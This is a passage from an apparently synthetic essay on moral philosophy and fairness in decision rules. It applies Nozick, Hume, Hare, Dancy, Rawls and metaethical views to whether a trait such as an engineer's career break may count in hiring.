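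Robert Nozick raised a different objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He suggested that, by Williams's reasoning, the only proper ground for giving someone a haircut is that they need one. But a barber may cut hair because he enjoys conversation or to pay for his studies, and it hardly seems unjust if he prefers talkative or generous customers. Nozick asked why the purpose of the activity should outrank the purposes of the person who performs it, and why doctors should differ from barbers. He thought that Williams was relying on the claim that society should provide for its members' important needs, which requires its own argument. He also complained that Williams ignored the fact that someone has to produce medical care.

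One can answer that doctors differ from barbers because people can die of an untreated illness but not of long hair. This seems a good answer, but it relies on how much the need matters rather than on what medicine is for. It also doesn't answer Nozick's question for employment, where the owner's purpose may simply be profit, as it was for the restaurant owner with racist customers.

Williams doesn't think relevance to a task is enough to make a path fair. He imagines a society whose warriors enjoy great prestige and once came only from rich families. Reformers open the positions to everyone through a test of strength, but the rich still win nearly all the places because poor people are undernourished and so weaker. The path runs from wealth through nutrition and strength to selection, and strength is relevant to being a warrior. The rich say they exclude people for being weak, not for being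 poor. Williams finds this answer feeble because the society could change the distribution of wealth that makes poor people weak.

He applies the same idea to British children who took a selective school examination at eleven. If Smith had good conditions at home and Jones had bad but curable ones, it isn't enough to mark both papers by the same standard. We also have to regard the curable conditions as something done to Jones, not as part of who Jones is. Social scientists can investigate which conditions are curable, but the claim that Jones's opportunities should not depend on them is a further judgement.

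### The argument in four steps

We can now set out the argument that a claim of irrelevance always involves a moral commitment. Let $T$ be any trait.

1. A decision rule ignores $T$.
2. Ignoring $T$ is justified only if $T$ gives no reason, in this setting, to treat people differently.
3. "$T$ gives no reason" is a claim about reasons, and therefore a normative claim.
4. So anyone who considers the rule justified has a normative commitment.

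The condition for ignoring $T$ is too strict. Insurers had a reason to charge men and women different prices, since sex predicted their risks, but the EU still required them to ignore it. A teacher may hide the names on exam papers because she doesn't trust herself to grade fairly, even though she knows something useful about some of the pupils. We should allow that $T$ gives a reason, as long as better reasons for ignoring it prevail. This correction doesn't weaken the argument, because a claim about which reasons should prevail is also normative.

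The step from "no reason" to "a normative claim" is more contestable. Väyrynen, in *Normative Explanation and Justification*, notes that views differ on whether the fact that there is no reason not to do something is a normative fact. An astronomer can deny that the stars shape people's characters without practising astrology. Perhaps a lender can likewise deny that star signs give her any reason to refuse a loan without doing ethics, because she is only declining to accept a claim that somebody else would have to defend. Williams's remarks about the emperor suggest a similar thought.

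By contrast, someone who says that animals' pain gives us no reason to change how we farm is taking a controversial moral position. The difference seems to be that pain, unlike a star sign, is an obvious candidate for a reason. By that test, ignoring the engineer's career break is a substantial moral choice, because an employer could sensibly offer her loss of speed as a reason. Ignoring her star sign requires only the ordinary view that lenders and employers shouldn't act arbitrarily. That view is still normative, but hardly anyone disputes it.

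The argument therefore succeeds if "normative commitment" means any claim about what ought to be done or what counts as a good reason. It doesn't follow that someone who makes such a claim must accept a general principle, or that the claim can't also be a fact.

Väyrynen's own proposal is that a complete explanation of why something is good, wrong or unfair must identify features that would go some way towards justifying a response to it. An explanation of why water boils at 100°C at sea level doesn't have to do this. Suppose a designer labels the path through teachers' marks unfair because it carries most of the gap between boys and girls. She has described the path but hasn't yet explained what is wrong with it. If she says instead that it's unfair because teachers marked girls down for the same work, she has given a reason that goes some way towards justifying a correction.

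### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that writers on morality begin with statements about what is and is not the case, and then move without warning to what ought and ought not to be. Since "ought" expresses something new, he thought that they should explain how they had derived it. A lender makes this move by arguing:

- Sex makes no difference to whether people repay.
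- So lenders ought to ignore sex.

The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that lenders ought to ignore whatever makes no difference to repayment. A charity that lends to women because banks refuse them would reject this premise, even if it agreed about who repays.

Readers of Hume disagree about how much he meant to claim. His remark shows at least that the lender's argument needs another premise, but it doesn't show that the premise is false or that nobody could know it to be true.

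Moral *naturalists* think that some moral claims state facts of the same general kind that scientists study. A naturalist might say that a path is unfair when it leaves people worse off than they would be under some other arrangement that everyone could live with. Economists and psychologists could then help discover whether the path through the career break is unfair. Naturalists needn't claim that this is what the word "unfair" means. People used the word "water" for centuries before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and nobody could have deduced this from the word's meaning. The gap between "is" and "ought" might likewise be between two ways of describing a single fact.

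In *Principia Ethica* (1903) G. E. Moore objected that whatever natural property we choose, we can still sensibly ask whether a thing that has it is good. The comparison with water weakens this objection, since people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O. But chemists could settle that question by experiment, and it is less clear what experiment would show that unfairness is one natural property rather than another. A rival naturalist might identify unfairness with the effects of past discrimination, and both naturalists could still agree about every consequence of counting career breaks.

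*An Application in Metaethics* (2021), a lecture handout, describes how people who aren't naturalists can accept that ordinary facts explain why an action is wrong, while holding that the claim "it is wrong *because* of those facts" is itself normative. For example, a psychologist can establish that teachers' expectations steered girls away from physics. On this view, psychology alone can't establish that the steering makes the path through department choice unfair, even if nothing else makes it unfair. In Waldron's voting example, too, the moral judgement is in the link between ordinary facts.

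### Relevance with and without principles

R. M. Hare argued in *The Language of Morals* (1952) and *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that anyone who makes a moral judgement prescribes a way of acting, and must be willing to prescribe the same in every relevantly similar case. In one of his examples, B wants to send A to prison for an unpaid debt, but B also owes money to C. If B says that creditors ought to imprison their debtors, he must accept that C ought to imprison him.

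This condition, *universalisability*, rules out some convenient claims about relevance. In Waldron's example, the only red-haired guest at a party announces that redheads should get more cake. We suspect he chose hair colour because it favours him and would drop the principle if his hair were brown. Similarly, a lender who says that race matters must be prepared to accept being refused a loan if he belonged to the other race.

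Most people wouldn't accept it, but some might. Hare discussed the fanatic who would want Nazis to kill him too if he turned out to be Jewish, and conceded that logic alone couldn't refute such a person. Universalisability also permits very detailed principles. "Employers may count a career break if it reduces speed, unless unequal pay led to it" applies to everyone, and so does the same sentence without the exception. To choose between them, we have to imagine ourselves in each position and decide what we could accept. For Hare, then, someone who calls a trait irrelevant is adopting a principle, though facts about how people would be affected help determine which principles they can accept.

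Particularists deny that moral reasons depend on principles. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature which counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Usually, the fact that I borrowed a book from you is a reason to give it back. But if I find out that you stole it from a library, I may have no reason at all to return it to you. Dancy thinks that reasons for belief work the same way. The fact that an object looks red is normally a reason to think that it is red, but not if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red.

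Race fits this pattern in some ways. It gives a bank no reason to refuse a loan, but it may give a film director a reason to prefer a black actor for the part of Martin Luther King. A defender of principles will say that the principle only needs more detail, and that "Race is irrelevant except where a role depends on it" covers both cases. The particularist replies that we write each exception after recognising it, and that nobody has a complete list in advance.

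*An Application in Metaethics* gives another reason to doubt that principles explain why actions are right or wrong. Take the principle that an action is required if and only if, *and because*, it maximises happiness. If this is true, the fact that an action maximises happiness already fully explains why it is required, and adding the principle contributes nothing. Without "because", the principle states only that required actions and happiness-maximising ones always coincide, and a reliable coincidence needn't explain anything. If breaking promises is always wrong, then breaking promises on a Tuesday is always wrong too, but the day doesn't explain why. The argument doesn't prove that there are no true principles, but if it works, a designer can explain why a path is unfair by pointing to what happened along it, without also citing a rule.

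Particularism is hard to put into a program. A path label applies to everyone whose record the path influences, but a particularist would want to know why each applicant took a career break and what she lost by taking it. The firm could ask a person to review every case, but reviewers can be biased or inconsistent, and applicants may want to know in advance how the firm will judge them. A particularist can therefore support a fixed label as a practical compromise while denying that it captures what makes each decision fair.

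### Justified or merely stipulated

No dataset contains the correct path labels, but that doesn't mean designers make them up. We can't read some facts from data, yet we don't invent them either. For example, Euclid proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers without counting them, and the result didn't depend on any choice of his.

We *stipulate* something when our decision is enough to settle it. A country can decide to drive on the left, and it hasn't made a mistake if its neighbours drive on the right. Kusner and colleagues stipulate that $A$ stands for the protected attribute. But if a designer then makes $A$ stand for sex, others can criticise that choice, for example by pointing out that disabled applicants also face discrimination. Sometimes one rule contains both kinds of decision. American law protects workers against age discrimination from their fortieth birthday. The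 legislature might just as well have chosen 41, but it needed a reason to protect older workers at all.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a label correct when nobody has measured or stipulated it. Suppose a designer labels as unfair the path from sex through the career break to the hiring decision. Suppose also that everyone agrees that unequal pay led the engineer to stop work, and that she will now work more slowly for a year.

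A *moral realist* thinks the label is true or false whatever the designer or anyone else believes. If an employer who knows the same facts disagrees with the designer and calls the path fair, at least one of them is mistaken, and they can look for the mistake by comparing cases. For example, they might ask whether the employer could count a similar loss of speed in a man injured by a careless driver. If the designer would allow that, she has to explain why unequal pay is different. The realist's main difficulty is to explain how careful comparison brings us closer to the truth and not just to more consistent opinions. Naturalists appeal to the effects of moral facts on people's lives, while other realists compare ethics with mathematics, where we also learn by reasoning.

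A *constructivist* thinks that a label is correct if it would result from a suitable agreement or procedure. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their position in society. He applied this question to a society's main institutions, but we can borrow the idea. Suppose that nobody knows whether they will be the engineer, the rival applicant or the employer, and that the two possible rules would lead to these annual incomes, in thousands of pounds.

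| Rule | Engineer | Rival | Employer | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the break | 50 | 95 | 100 | 50 | 81.7 |
| Ignore the break | 70 | 70 | 95 | 70 | 78.3 |

People who want to make the lowest income as high as possible, as Rawls's reasoning suggests, will ignore the break and label the path unfair. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people in this position should maximise the average, which here means counting the break. Waldron mentions both as possible ways of showing equal concern, so the constructivist can calculate a label from the figures only after defending one procedure against the other.

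An *expressivist* thinks that when the designer calls the path unfair, she is voicing a commitment rather than describing the path. The commitment may be a refusal to let unequal pay count against the engineer a second time. She and the employer can disagree without disputing any fact, as two people can when one wants to spend their shared savings and the other doesn't. Critics ask what "unfair" then means in the sentence "If the path is unfair, the program must remove its effect." Someone who thinks the path is fair can accept this sentence without expressing an objection to the path. The philosopher Simon Blackburn answers that people who accept such a sentence commit themselves to a combination of attitudes. If they object to the path, they can't also be content for the program to leave its effect in place.

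On this account the designer still can't label paths however she likes. If she objects to unequal pay when it leads to a career break, but lets the program set salary offers by past earnings, the employer can ask her to explain the difference. If she has no good answer, she may have to give up one of the two labels. A realist would ask her the same question, but because an inconsistency would show that she had made a mistake somewhere. A constructivist who required people's actual agreement would also have to consult the people the rule affects, including parents who are still at home and have never appeared in the firm's records.
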